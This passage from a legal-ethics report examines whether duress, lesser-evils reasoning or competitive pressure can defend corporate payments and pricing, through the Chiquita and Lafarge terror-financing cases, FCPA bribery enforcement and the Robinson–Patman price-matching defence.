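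In July 2025 a court in Antioquia, the Colombian department that includes much of Urabá, convicted seven former executives of aggravated conspiracy. It sentenced them to 11 years and 3 months in prison and ordered their immediate arrest, according to Finance Colombia. The Tico Times' *Chiquita Executives Convicted in Colombia for Financing Death Squads* (2025) put the fine at $3.4 million. Cote's *Details of the Sentence that Convicted Chiquita Executives for Financing the AUC* (2025) reported that the executives had failed to prove that the payments were extortion. Having to prove this was a heavier burden than John Park faced in the United States.

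### Did paying save more lives than it cost?

To justify the payments as the lesser evil, Chiquita would have to show that they prevented more harm than they caused. The danger to its workers was real. The company pointed out in 2007 that at least one employee had been killed in Colombia, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2007). But the AUC was also killing other people, and the prosecutors argued that Chiquita's money helped buy the group's weapons and ammunition, whatever the company's reasons for paying.

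Nobody has worked out how many lives the payments saved or how many deaths they caused. In the Florida litigation, Chiquita argued that the families could not show that their relatives would otherwise have lived, because its payments were a tiny fraction of the AUC's income, most of which came from drugs. This is a serious argument about whether Chiquita caused a particular death, and if it is right, it also reduces the harm that a justification has to outweigh. But Chiquita would then need to explain why the AUC would have attacked its workers over such a small sum.

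A plausible explanation is that an extortionist may punish one small refusal so that everyone else keeps paying. But this makes each company's payment part of a system. Ever Veloza García, a former AUC commander, testified that all the banana companies had paid. If Chiquita was justified in paying, so were competitors who faced the same threat, and together they could go on financing the group that threatened them all. A lesser-evils defence would have to count the harm this financing did to people outside the industry, who got no protection in return.

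The prosecutors also doubted that the payments did much for the workers. They asked how paying protected employees away from the farms, or their families and neighbours at any time, and what else Chiquita had done to keep its staff safe. The cash procedure had even increased the danger to one senior Banadex officer, because it passed the money through his salary and made him look richer to kidnappers.

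For the payments to be justified, Chiquita must also have made them in order to save lives. In 1997 one officer called the payments a "cost of doing business in Colombia", and another approved a payment, commenting that next year's needed to be less. These callous-sounding remarks are weak evidence by themselves, since a frightened parent might also haggle with a kidnapper. The failure to discuss stopping the payments is stronger evidence that saving lives was not the reason for them. So is Keiser's admission, because a threat that had no bearing on the decision cannot justify it.

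The option of selling affects this defence less obviously, because selling would have ended Chiquita's part in the payments without necessarily saving anyone. A buyer would have taken over the workers and probably the AUC's demands. If the buyer had paid, the AUC would have been just as rich, and if the buyer had refused, the workers might have been in just as much danger. Closing the farms would have done more, because the AUC charged according to banana production, but the workers would have lost their jobs.

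Chiquita could also have asked for help, but it told neither government about the AUC's demands until April 2003. Asking might not have achieved much in Colombia, where the government had encouraged banana companies to support convivirs. Still, it is hard for Chiquita to argue that paying was necessary when it had not tried the alternatives.

Repetition makes the payments even harder to justify. A single payment of some tens of thousands of dollars, to buy time while the company moved its staff to safety, could well have prevented more deaths than it caused, but six years of payments gave the AUC a regular income. As the company learned more about the AUC, it also needed to reconsider whether protecting its staff justified funding the group. By September 2001, lawmakers had banned payments to designated terrorist groups. That ban arguably settled the question, which would rule out a lesser-evils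 defence under section 3.02.

### Could Chiquita have been expected to leave?

To be excused, Chiquita would not have to show that its payments prevented more deaths than they caused. Leaving aside whether a company can feel fear, its directors in Cincinnati could in principle claim duress based on a threat to workers in Urabá under section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, though probably not under English law.

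Selling matters much more here because it would have freed Chiquita from the pressure to pay, even if the buyer had gone on paying. Colombia was the company's most profitable operation by 2003, so leaving would mainly have cost it money, and a threat to profits is not duress. An employee who carried the cash in Santa Marta might have had an excuse if he feared for his life. The directors were not in that position, and they had the authority to sell.

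Chiquita could reply that leaving would have abandoned its workers to the AUC. This is the best argument for staying, but it would be more convincing if the company had looked for a buyer who could protect the workers, or paid for those most at risk to move. The prosecutors' last question to the company was whether it would have stayed in Colombia indefinitely, regardless of profit, just to be able to pay the AUC.

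The outside lawyers were right that a duress defence can fail over time. Chiquita's failed because the company had time to find a way out, and every month made it less reasonable not to have found one. Time alone would not have defeated the defence, since a hostage whose captors force him to work every day for six years is as coerced on the last day as on the first. The AUC's demand in 1997 may have left little time to think, but by the audit committee's meeting in 2000, the company had had about three years. Aguirre later needed only about five months to stop the payments and complete a sale.

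The repeated payments also raise the question of prior fault. Prosecutors acknowledged that Chiquita did not seek out the AUC, but the company had already been paying guerrillas for about eight years, so it knew what doing business in those regions involved. Once the AUC was making demands every month, staying meant accepting that more would follow. If recklessly getting into such a situation forfeits the defence, it is hard to see why recklessly staying in one should be treated very differently.

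The payments after April 2003 are the worst for Chiquita in one respect, because it knew by then that they were illegal. Yet it could have had a fairly good excuse for them if it had put Banadex up for sale that month and paid only until it found a buyer. Stopping overnight might have put workers at risk, and the officials had admitted that the problem was complicated, so Chiquita could have said that it was leaving as fast as it safely could. But in December the director who had raised withdrawal in April was still urging the board to sell.

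### Lafarge in Syria

The French cement company Lafarge also said that armed groups had extorted money from it. In 2013 and 2014 its Syrian subsidiary paid €5,593,897 to Islamic State and two other groups while keeping a cement plant open during the civil war. In 2022 Lafarge accepted a US plea agreement covering some of the same facts. A Paris court tried the company and eight individuals from 18 November to 19 December 2025, and convicted all nine on 13 April 2026.

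The court rejected the claim of extortion because Lafarge's many emails showed no sign of it, according to the court's summary (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *16e chambre correctionnelle*, 2026). It also found that the French state had not asked the company to stay in Syria, and said that such a request would have been no defence. According to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), the presiding judge found that the company had "full decision-making autonomy" and could have shut the plant once it learned what the groups wanted. Its payments had bought raw materials, passes for its trucks and relief from Turkish competitors.

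Lafarge also said it had kept its employees safe. But it had evacuated its foreign staff in 2012, when other French companies were stopping work in Syria, and left its Syrian staff to run the plant. The Syrian workers testified that they had to pass snipers and checkpoints to get there, and that the company threatened to dismiss them if they stayed away. The judge called the safety argument a pretext. The argument was weaker than Chiquita's because closing the plant would have spared Lafarge's workers those journeys, whereas many of Chiquita's workers presumably lived in territory the AUC controlled.

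The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum for financing terrorism, and imposed a customs fine of €4.57 million on the company and four former executives jointly. Bruno Lafont, its former chief executive, received six years in prison, and his deputy Christian Herrault received five. All the defendants have appealed, according to Global Cement's *Lafarge to appeal conviction for financing terrorist groups in Syria* (2026). By late May the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) had placed Lafont and Herrault under judicial supervision.

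About 190 former Syrian employees asked to join the case as victims. The court turned them down because French law treats financing terrorism as an offence against the public interest only, and they have still received no compensation.

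## Paying bribes where competitors pay them

Chiquita could at least say that people might die if it stopped paying. Companies that bribe foreign officials to win contracts often do so because they expect a competitor to pay if they don't. Congress made such bribes a crime in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. In February 2025 President Donald Trump paused most new enforcement of the Act, arguing that it made American companies less competitive.

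### What the Act forbids

The Act makes it a crime to give a foreign official anything of value to influence an official decision, induce a breach of duty or gain an improper advantage, if the purpose is to win or keep business. The federal judge Shira Scheindlin (2008), in *United States v. Kozeny*, explained that the giver must also have a corrupt intent, meaning that they intend the payment to make the official misuse their position. Prosecutors do not have to show that the official accepted the money.

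The Act has an exception for payments that speed up routine government business, such as processing a permit. It also gives a defence to anyone whose payment was lawful under the written laws of the official's country. A custom of paying does not meet that test, even if everyone in the country follows it. People who rely on either provision are denying wrongdoing.

Suppose an American and a foreign construction company are bidding to build a port, and the minister in charge lets both know that he expects a bribe of 2% of the price. The American company refuses, and the foreign one pays and gets the contract. The American executives may well wonder what refusing achieved, since the minister is no less corrupt and their company has lost the work.

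### Frederic Bourke and the Azerbaijani oil company

In the mid-1990s Azerbaijan began selling off state companies. Its president, Heydar Aliyev, could decide whether and when to sell the state oil company, SOCAR. The Department of Justice (2008) accused the investor Frederic Bourke of conspiring with others to bribe senior officials so that the sale would go ahead and the group could profit by buying privatization vouchers.

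Bourke relied on the defence for payments that are lawful where they are made. Azerbaijan's criminal code punished giving a bribe with three to eight years in prison, but it freed the giver from "criminal responsibility" if an official had extorted the bribe or if the giver voluntarily reported it afterwards. Bourke said officials had extorted the payments and that he had reported them to the president. He argued that if Azerbaijan could not punish him, the payments must have been lawful there.

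Scheindlin rejected this in October 2008. She held that the American defence depends on whether the payment was lawful, whereas the Azerbaijani provision served "to excuse the payer, not the payment". Her distinction is very close to Fletcher's between the deed and the person. She relied on a 1990 resolution of the Soviet Supreme Court, which both sides accepted as relevant. Under that resolution, people who escaped punishment in this way had still committed the elements of the offence and could not claim their money back.

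She also reasoned that if reporting a bribe made it lawful, Azerbaijan could not prosecute the official who took it. This argument is weaker, because legislators can punish one side of a payment and not the other. In December 2023 Congress made it a crime for foreign officials to demand or accept bribes. Unlike the law against paying such bribes, the new law has no exception for payments that speed up routine business. In November 2026 prosecutors announced the first case under it, against a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta, but they have not publicly charged the company that allegedly paid her for appointments. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) suggests that the difference between the two laws might explain this. The company may also have cooperated, or may face charges later.

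The two Azerbaijani exemptions have different purposes. The one for extortion looks like an excuse, since it concerns pressure on the payer. The one for reporting does not depend on pressure, so someone who paid out of greed could use it. Scheindlin explained that the state gives up prosecuting payers who come forward in order to catch corrupt officials. According to the Soviet resolution, reporting also frees the payer's accomplices, whereas an excuse normally covers only the person who has it. The exemption therefore gives the state a reason not to punish, whether or not the payer was to blame. Scheindlin compared the exemption to a time limit on prosecutions, which does not make the crime lawful when it expires.

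### A dynamited rig and the price of entry

Bourke could still argue that he lacked corrupt intent because officials had extorted the money. A 1977 Senate report had explained that the Act would cover a payment that an official demands as the price of entering a market or obtaining a contract, but not "true extortion", such as a payment to an official to keep an oil rig from being dynamited. Scheindlin adopted this distinction and offered to explain true extortion to the jury if Bourke produced evidence of it. She added that a threat of death or serious injury could also support a defence of duress.

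The Senate report drew the distinction because someone who pays to enter a market makes a "conscious decision" to pay. That can't be the whole difference, because the owner of the rig also decides consciously. Scheindlin's explanation is better. The investor, she wrote, "could have turned his back and walked away", and the owner of the rig could not. An owner who refuses to pay loses something he already has, and perhaps his crew as well. The investor would lose only the chance of a profit to which he had no right, which leaves him no worse off than before he met the official. Walking away would also be easier for him than it was for Chiquita, which had farms to sell and workers to worry about.

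In this report's terms, someone who pays under true extortion can deny wrongdoing, because they lack the intent that the offence requires. Scheindlin noted that American lawyers generally do not regard an extorted payment as a bribe, whereas Azerbaijani law regards it as a bribe but relieves the payer of responsibility. The American rule may be more generous than duress in one respect, because a company that pays to save an empty rig protects only property, which would not be enough for duress under section 2.09.

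The case is harder when a company already has a factory in the country and must pay a bribe or lose its licence. If it refuses, it will be much worse off. The Soviet court's definition of extortion would cover this, since it included threats to the payer's "legal interests". But the American Act applies to bribes for keeping business as well as winning it, so a court would probably not accept the threatened loss of a licence as true extortion. The factory's managers are still less to blame than somebody who bribes to enter the market.

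An excuse based on competition is weaker than either of these. The foreign company bidding for the port has not threatened the American one. Its willingness to pay bribes makes an honest competitor more likely to lose the contract, but any company that bids for a contract risks losing it. If the American company would collapse without the port, Silver and Garofalo's moral excuse might begin to apply, but it would not help in court.

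In 2009 a jury convicted Bourke of conspiring to violate the Act and of making false statements, and Scheindlin (2009), in *United States v. Kozeny*, refused him an acquittal or a new trial. Yannett, Hecker and Michaels (2011), in *Third Circuit Weighs in on the Extortion Defense to Bribery*, report that people accused of federal bribery rarely raise an extortion defense, and that it succeeds even more rarely.

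### Could the bribe have been right?

The American bidder might instead say that paying would have been justified. It could argue that since the minister was going to take a bribe from someone, its own bribe would have done no extra harm and would have saved American jobs.

This fails as a lesser-evils defence. The jobs would have come at the expense of the foreign company's workers, so it is hard to see what greater harm the bribe would have prevented. The foreign company could also make the same argument about the American one, and then each bribe would make the other harmless. In any case, Congress has settled the matter, because winning business cannot be a reason to allow an offence defined as paying officials to win business. Gardner would say that the prohibition excludes that reason.

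The American company has a better argument if the foreign company's breakwater would collapse and drown people. It could then claim to have saved lives, which is at least the right kind of reason. It would have to show that it paid the bribe for that reason, and that it could not have stopped the project by publishing the engineering evidence. But this argument no longer depends on competition, because it would be just as good if the foreign company had won the contract honestly.

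### The order and the guidelines

Trump signed Executive Order 14209, *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), on 10 February 2025. It barred the Attorney General from starting new investigations or enforcement actions for 180 days, except in individual cases that she approved. It also required her to review existing cases and write new guidelines.

Trump justified the order by saying that "overexpansive and unpredictable" enforcement against "routine business practices in other nations" wasted prosecutors' time and harmed American competitiveness. He added that national security depends partly on American companies gaining advantages in critical minerals, deep-water ports and other infrastructure, and that enforcement interfered with his authority over foreign policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement*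 (2025), a fact sheet issued with the order, described an "uneven playing field" on which American companies may not do what is "common among international competitors".

Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, ended the pause on 9 June 2025 with the Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). He told prosecutors to consider whether a bribe was connected to drug cartels or other international criminal groups, whether it threatened national security, and whether it had denied "specific and identifiable" American companies a fair chance to compete. He also told them to focus on serious cases, such as those with large or carefully hidden bribes, to consider whether a foreign authority was willing and able to act, and not to choose targets by nationality.

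Blanche's argument about competition is almost the reverse of the White House's, which was that American companies lose business because they are not allowed to follow their competitors' practices. Blanche worried that honest companies lose business because their competitors bribe, which is a reason to prosecute bribery. He added in a footnote that the biggest cases under the Act had overwhelmingly been against foreign companies. If so, the Act was already helping to make competition fairer.

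### A defence and a reason not to enforce

People who say "our competitors do it" about a bribe may mean that the company was not to blame, which is an excuse. They may mean that the company was right to pay, which is a justification. Or they may mean that the government should not punish one company while its competitors go free. This last claim can be true even if the company has neither an excuse nor a justification.

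Suppose the police in a town pull over speeding drivers only if they belong to a particular church. These drivers had no good reason to speed and nobody forced them to, but the police still shouldn't single them out. Similarly, if both bidders for the port offered the minister money out of greed, the American executive has no defence, but the US government might reasonably decide not to prosecute him if prosecution would only hand the contract to someone equally corrupt.

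A successful excuse or justification means that the defendant should be acquitted, but unequal enforcement can also be corrected by prosecuting the other side. Unequal enforcement also doesn't help the executive decide whether to pay, because the bribe is just as wrong whether or not anyone will prosecute it. Trump's order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a defendant cannot use it as a defence. It also does not bind later presidents. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill that would allow ten years for bringing cases under the Act, so that future administrations could prosecute recent bribes.

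The voting-machine company Smartmatic claims in court that the US government singled it out for prosecution because it had sued Trump's allies for defamation over the 2020 US election. Prosecutors have charged its parent company over an alleged $1 million bribery scheme connected to the 2016 Philippine elections. They reply that the investigation began in 2018 and that they charged the company only after settlement talks failed. On 3 November 2026 Judge Kathleen Williams found "some evidence" for the company's claim and ordered the government to disclose some information about how the charges came about (Naham, 2026, *Judge issues major order forcing DOJ to show her how Smartmatic case came into existence*). If Smartmatic wins on this ground, the court will not have decided that paying bribes was right or excusable.

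A company that escapes prosecution may still owe something for the wrong. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) describes how the French medical-device company Balt reported bribes paid to a hospital doctor and cooperated with prosecutors, who then declined to charge it. Balt still had to give up $1.2 million in profits. Under the Justice Department's policy, companies that avoid charges in this way must also compensate any victims.

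### Enforcement in late 2026

American enforcement has shrunk but not stopped. The Justice Department brought seven actions under the Act in 2025, only two of them against companies, according to WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review*. It averaged more than 40 a year in Trump's first term. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the Act through civil cases, listed none in 2025, and Jaeger found that this had last happened in 1999. The Commission had brought none in 2026 either, as of July.

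In July 2026 the Nebraska grain company Scoular agreed to pay over $10 million in a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to certain conditions. Miller & Chevalier's *Crossing Borders* (2026) reports that Scoular had paid Mexican officials about $400,000 over six years to avoid $6.5 million in fees and other costs at the border. The argument that a company must bribe to keep up with its competitors would not help Scoular much, since a competitor that paid its fees in full would have been at a disadvantage.

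Prosecutors have also continued to pursue individuals. In October 2026 two former managers pleaded guilty and a judge upheld a banker's conviction, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). But these cases show little about how many new investigations are under way, because prosecutors had charged one manager in 2013 and filed a sealed complaint against the other in 2022.

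The most prominent case to be dropped was against a foreigner. In 2024 prosecutors accused the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani and others over a scheme to pay Indian officials roughly $265 million for solar-energy contracts. In May 2026 the Justice Department asked to drop the charges. It later told the judge that the alleged conduct had not affected American companies, that India was investigating it and that it "was not egregious". The first two are reasons for the United States not to prosecute, and none of the three is an excuse or a justification. CBS News' *Judge grants DOJ's request to dismiss charges against billionaire Adani* reported that the judge dismissed the charges against Adani in August but criticized the department's handling of the case and kept the charges against some of the other defendants.

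### For and against the policy

The best case for the policy starts with how little a prosecution achieves if American companies stop bribing and their competitors do not. The minister still gets his 2%, the public still pays for it, and the port may go to a company controlled by a hostile government. Prosecutors can't pursue every bribe, so they should choose cases where they can do some good. Unpredictable enforcement can also frighten honest companies away from countries where it is hard to tell a courtesy from a bribe. Blanche's guidelines answer these concerns and still allow serious cases to be prosecuted.

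However, this argument assumes that American companies are the ones held back, and Blanche's footnote suggests that weaker enforcement would also benefit many of the foreign companies that bribe most. Other countries also prosecute bribery. The EU adopted common anti-corruption rules in April 2026, and the next month the British company Ultra Electronics agreed to pay £10 million in fines and £4.8 million in costs over contracts in Oman and Algeria. But this was the Serious Fraud Office's first such agreement in several years, which gives the White House's complaint some support.

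The government could make competition fairer by pressing other countries to do more against bribery, as it has tried to do with Brazil. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) reports that in July the United States imposed a 25% tariff on Brazilian imports, partly because it judged that Brazil did too little to fight bribery. That complaint is awkward while the United States is cutting back its own enforcement. Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, argues that the pause and staff cuts have weakened both America's enforcement and its leadership against corruption.

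Weaker enforcement also harms American companies that refuse to bribe. They may lose contracts to other American companies as well as to foreign ones, and their executives can less convincingly tell a minister that paying him would send them to prison. Announcing the pause made this worse because, in Dan-Cohen's terms, it was an instruction to officials that the public could hear, and an executive could easily mistake it for permission. Prosecutors could have concentrated on the most harmful cases without a public pause.

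Blanche's guidelines tell prosecutors to ask whether a bribe harmed American companies, but not whether it harmed people in the country where it was paid. In the port example, those people pay for the minister's 2% whichever company wins.

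## Matching a competitor's price under US law

The Robinson–Patman Act of 1936 limits when sellers can charge competing buyers different prices for the same goods, but it expressly lets them match a competitor's lower price. A company that cuts its price for one customer because a rival did so may therefore have a complete defence. By contrast, a company that bribes a minister cannot defend itself in an American court by arguing that its rival would have paid the bribe.

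### Price discrimination and section 2(b)

The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, forbids charging buyers different prices for goods "of like grade and quality" if this may substantially lessen competition, or injure competition with a buyer who knowingly gets the better price. Congress was mainly worried about large chains whose buying power won them discounts that small shops could not get. The Act lets sellers pass on real savings, such as the lower cost of delivering in bulk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a seller to stop discriminating, and an injured buyer can sue for three times its losses.

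Suppose a flour mill charges every bakery $20 a bag. A rival mill offers a large bakery chain the same flour at $18, and the chain shows the first mill the written offer. The first mill cuts its price to $18 for the chain but still charges $20 to a small bakery that costs no more to supply and competes with the chain for the same customers. If the small bakery buys 1,000 bags a year, it pays $2,000 more than it would at the chain's price.

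The mill has discriminated, but section 2(b) gives it a defence if it can prove that it cut the chain's price "in good faith" to match a competitor's offer. If it had charged the chain $17, it would have had no defence, because it would have beaten the offer instead of meeting it. The congressional committee that drafted the section explained that a seller who goes below the rival's price must give all its customers the same price or face liability.

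### A complete defence

In Detroit, Standard Oil sold gasoline to four large dealers for 1½ cents a gallon less than it charged about 350 small service stations. Two of the dealers passed on some of the discount by undercutting the prevailing price. The FTC found that this had injured competition with other stations. It refused to consider whether Standard had been matching rivals' offers, because it thought matching was no defence once such an injury was proved.

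The US Supreme Court rejected this view by five votes to three in *Standard Oil Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1951). It held that Standard had a complete defence if it had matched a competitor's lawful price in good faith, however much the stations had suffered. The court sent the case back for the FTC to decide whether Standard had done so.

One of the court's reasons was that the stations would have suffered anyway. If Standard had refused to match, the dealers could have bought equally cheap gasoline from its rivals. Likewise, if the mill had kept its price at $20, the chain would have bought from the rival at $18, and the small bakery would still have competed with a chain using $18 flour. A price of $17 would have hurt the small bakery more than the rival's offer alone would have. The limit on undercutting therefore roughly separates harm that would have happened anyway from harm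 that the seller adds.

The court also spoke of a seller's right of "self-defense against a price raid". The comparison is a little misleading, because self-defence injures an attacker and the small bakery has done nothing to the mill. In that respect, matching is more like breaking into a stranger's store to get tools for a rescue. But the court did not treat it as a lesser-evils defence either. The FTC had suggested weighing the harm to competing buyers against the benefit to the seller, and the court doubted that anyone could do this fairly without clearer standards from Congress. In effect, Congress had already done this weighing for every seller who meets the conditions.

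### Good faith and evidence

The US Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. A. E. Staley Manufacturing Co.* (1945) concerned a company that made glucose in Decatur, Illinois. Staley charged candy makers everywhere the Chicago price plus freight from Chicago, because its competitors did. Customers in Decatur paid $2.27 per hundred pounds, including 18 cents for freight from Chicago, even though the glucose was made in Decatur. Customers in Chicago paid $2.09, of which Staley spent 18 cents on delivery. Staley therefore earned 36 cents more per hundred pounds from a customer in Decatur than from one in Chicago, in a trade where a fraction of a cent could decide who got an order.

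The court held that Staley had adopted its competitors' whole pricing system instead of cutting its price to meet a competitor's. That system was itself partly unlawful, and Staley had shared in the high prices it produced. The court rejected "the excuse" that Staley was merely copying somebody else's unlawful practice.

The matched price must be lawful, so two sellers can't use each other's unlawful discounts as a defence, as two companies bidding for a port might try to do with bribes. The rival mill's $18 could be lawful if it charged everyone $18, or if the chain was cheaper to supply. The requirement is less strict in practice, because lower courts have held that whoever brings the case must prove that the rival's price was unlawful.

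Staley had also given some customers special terms because salesmen, brokers or the buyers themselves reported that competitors were offering the same. It did not try to check these reports, although buyers have a reason to exaggerate. The court said that a seller must at least show facts that would lead "a reasonable and prudent person" to believe that its price would meet a competitor's.

Asking a rival is the easiest way to check its price, but competitors who discuss their prices may end up fixing them. Several makers of gypsum board had telephoned one another to ask what they were charging particular customers. When the government prosecuted them for price fixing, they said they had needed the information for their defence under section 2(b). In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a seller needs only a good-faith belief about the rival's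 price, not certainty, and that courts must still examine such calls closely under the law against price fixing. A seller can instead ask the buyer for documents, or use what it knows of the market to judge whether the reported offer is plausible.

The defence therefore covers some mistakes. If the chain had shown the mill a convincing forgery of a $17 offer, the mill could have matched it and been protected. Fletcher and Gardner would say the mill was only excused, because the offer did not exist. The Act calls the defence a "justification" whether the offer is real or forged, which is closer to Greenawalt's view. The small bakery has a stronger grievance when the offer was forged, since nobody else would have sold the chain flour at $17.

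In *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. FTC* (1979), the defence protected a buyer who knew the seller was mistaken. The grocery chain A&P told the dairy company Borden that its bid to supply milk was far too high, and Borden made a much lower one, which A&P knew beat the rival's. The US Supreme Court held that Borden could reasonably rely on what a long-standing customer said, so the defence covered its bid. A buyer is liable only for knowingly inducing a price that the Act prohibits, so A&P was not liable either. On Fletcher's theory, the mistake could excuse Borden but not A&P, which did not share it. The court left open whether a buyer who lied would be protected.

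### Meeting the price without beating it

The Falls City brewery charged wholesalers in Indiana 10–30% more than it charged those in Kentucky. Evansville, Indiana, is less than ten miles from Henderson, Kentucky, and enough people drove across the state line for cheaper beer that shops in Henderson advertised in Evansville. Vanco, the brewery's wholesaler in Evansville, sued. The lower courts rejected the brewery's defence, partly because it had created the gap by raising prices in Indiana to increase its profits, not by cutting prices in Kentucky.

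In *Falls City Industries, Inc. v. Vanco Beverage, Inc.* (1983), the US Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. It held that a seller has to justify only its lower price, and may earn what it can from its other customers. The seller can match a rival's price across a whole area, to win new customers as well as to keep old ones. But the lower price must be a genuine response to the rival's price, and must "meet not beat" it. The seller may offer the lower price only to customers it reasonably believes could get the rival's price, and only while the competition lasts. The justices returned the case to the lower courts, which had never established what other brewers were charging in Kentucky.

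Together, these decisions would probably give the following results for the flour mill.

| What the mill does | Does it have the defence? |
|---|---|
| Charges the chain $18 after seeing the rival's written offer of $18 | Yes |
| Charges the chain $17 after seeing the same offer | No, because it has beaten the offer |
| Charges $17 because a trusted customer wrongly reports an offer of $17 | Yes, if a prudent seller would have believed the report |
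| Charges $18 because the chain says it can "do better elsewhere", without checking | Probably not |
| Goes on charging $18 after learning that no rival will sell to the chain that cheaply | No |

### The cases begun in 2024 and 2025

The antitrust lawyer Richard Steuer (2023) calls the defence the "trump card" that ends most inquiries under the Act. But no court ruled on it in the FTC's two recent cases.

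In December 2024 the FTC sued Southern Glazer's, which distributes about one in three bottles of wine and spirits in the United States, for giving large chains discounts that it denied to small shops, some only a few blocks away. In January 2025 the FTC sued PepsiCo over promotional terms for a large retailer, but dropped the case in May. In June 2026, Law360's *FTC Reaches 'Agreement In Principle' With Southern Glazer's* called the Southern Glazer's lawsuit the agency's "first, and now only" case under the Act in decades.

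The public argument about Southern Glazer's mostly concerned costs. According to McDermott's *FTC Targets Price Discrimination With New RPA Lawsuit*, the complaint tried to rebut in advance three defences other than price matching: that small shops could have had the same discounts, that the discounts reflected savings, and that market conditions had changed. Wilts (2026) reported in *Southern Glazer's previews defense at hearing on US FTC's Robinson-Patman case* that the company asked a judge for competitors' documents in March 2026. The company may have wanted the documents to show that it was matching rivals' offers, but they could have had other uses.

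The FTC and Southern Glazer's settled in October without an admission of wrongdoing. *FTC settles with Southern Glazer's* (Durbin, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thought the company could have justified most of the price differences by differences in cost. *Southern Glazer's, FTC Settlement Terms Announced* (Shanken News Daily, 2026) describes the proposed order, which still needed a judge's approval. For six years, it would cover nearly all of the company's sales to the five largest chains in 26 states. If the company gave a chain a much better price than it gave a nearby independent shop, it could remedy this by paying the shop 1.5 times the difference. By contrast, a seller whose section 2(b) defense succeeds owes the shop nothing under the Act.

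### Why matching is justified and not merely excused

The small bakery loses money even when the mill has a defence, so by Fletcher's test the mill is not simply denying wrongdoing. Justice Stanley Reed, dissenting in *Standard Oil*, called the company's plea "not a denial of that discriminatory practice but a complete justification".

The defence also works like a justification in practice. The mill's lawyers can tell it beforehand which offers it may match, and *Defenses*, a chapter of a primer on the Act, gives sellers this kind of advice. Nobody would think worse of the mill for training its salespeople to ask for a written offer and keep a copy. But a driver who takes work in a gang's territory because he expects a court to excuse him would probably lose the excuse.

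The mill can also match prices as often as it likes. Chiquita's lawyers warned that a duress defence could weaken if used repeatedly, but section 2(b) protects a seller's hundredth match of a real offer as fully as its first. The mill doesn't need to show that it was under irresistible pressure. In *Standard Oil* the justices imagined a seller whose survival depended on one customer, but they did not make such dependence a condition of the defence, and *Falls City* allows matching for profit. Congress expected sellers to know about section 2(b) and use it, so in Dan-Cohen's terms it is a rule for the public as well as for judges.

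### Why competing buyers can be expected to bear the loss

Companies can plan on this permission and use it repeatedly, which would be alarming if it covered burning technicians or paying a paramilitary group. It is easier to accept for price matching because the losses are financial and fall on businesses that chose to compete. The small bakery can ask the rival mill for the same $18, and if it gets an offer, its own supplier may match that too. The bakery could also lose customers to a cheaper competitor at any time without anyone wronging it. The chain's customers may get cheaper bread.

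This argument is weaker when a small shop has little real choice. The rival mill may want only large orders, and a distributor that sells a third of the country's wine and spirits may be hard to avoid. Congress passed the Act because it thought bargaining power was unequal, so telling small shops to bargain harder is not enough. Reed thought Congress had wanted the FTC to decide when matching a price was worth the harm to these shops. His approach would have protected them better, but sellers could not have known in advance which offers they could safely match.

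A further reason is that the chain buys each bag of flour from only one mill. When the first mill matches the offer, its sale replaces the rival's, so the small bakery faces one cheaply supplied competitor either way. Many safety risks are different. If two chemical plants in the same valley both skip their pressure tests, the neighbours face two untested lines instead of one, and the second plant's operator cannot claim that its own line would have been dangerous anyway. The neighbours also never agreed to compete with anyone. Both differences matter for the clauses that let some AI developers relax their safeguards if their rivals do.

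An act is not justified merely because it replaces a rival's act, or the port bidder's bribe would be justified too. Section 2(b) is meant for sellers who match a rival's lawful price, not for those who copy a rival's crime.

### When companies say that competition itself is the problem

Courts have been much less sympathetic to companies that respond to competition by agreeing to restrict it. In the mid-1930s, major oil companies in the Midwest arranged to buy surplus gasoline from small refiners so that cheap sales would not lower the market price. They said they were remedying ruinous competition. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court would not consider whether they were right. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that Congress had not allowed "the age-old cry of ruinous competition" to be a defence to price fixing. It also did not help the companies that some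 government officials might have known about the programme and tacitly approved of it.

The oil companies may have been under more pressure than a seller who matches a price to win a new customer, so they would have had the better defence if pressure were what mattered. Each mill can charge $18 because the other does, and the chain benefits. If the mills instead agree to hold the price at $20, every bakery pays more, and neither mill can say that this would have happened without their agreement.

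*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) was harder because the society said it was protecting the public. Its code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to bid unrealistically low and then do careless work on buildings and bridges, which could endanger lives.

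The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether low bids ever lead to dangerous work. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress had already chosen competition, and that courts could not accept a defence that assumes competition is unreasonable. He added that many products can cause serious harm if they are badly made, so accepting the society's argument would let many other industries stop competing too. His reasoning resembles the condition in section 3.02 that the legislature must not already have settled the matter. The society's ban was also a crude way to protect the public, since it applied to simple projects as well as complicated ones. A rule against unsafe designs would have addressed the danger more directly.

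Under the decision, a careful company cannot agree with its rivals to stop competing on price, and it usually cannot excuse dangerous work by pointing out that they charge less. It can still ask legislators to impose the same safety rules on everyone. Because companies can do this, Heath's condition that they must have lobbied for such rules before they can plead competitive pressure is more reasonable than it first appears.

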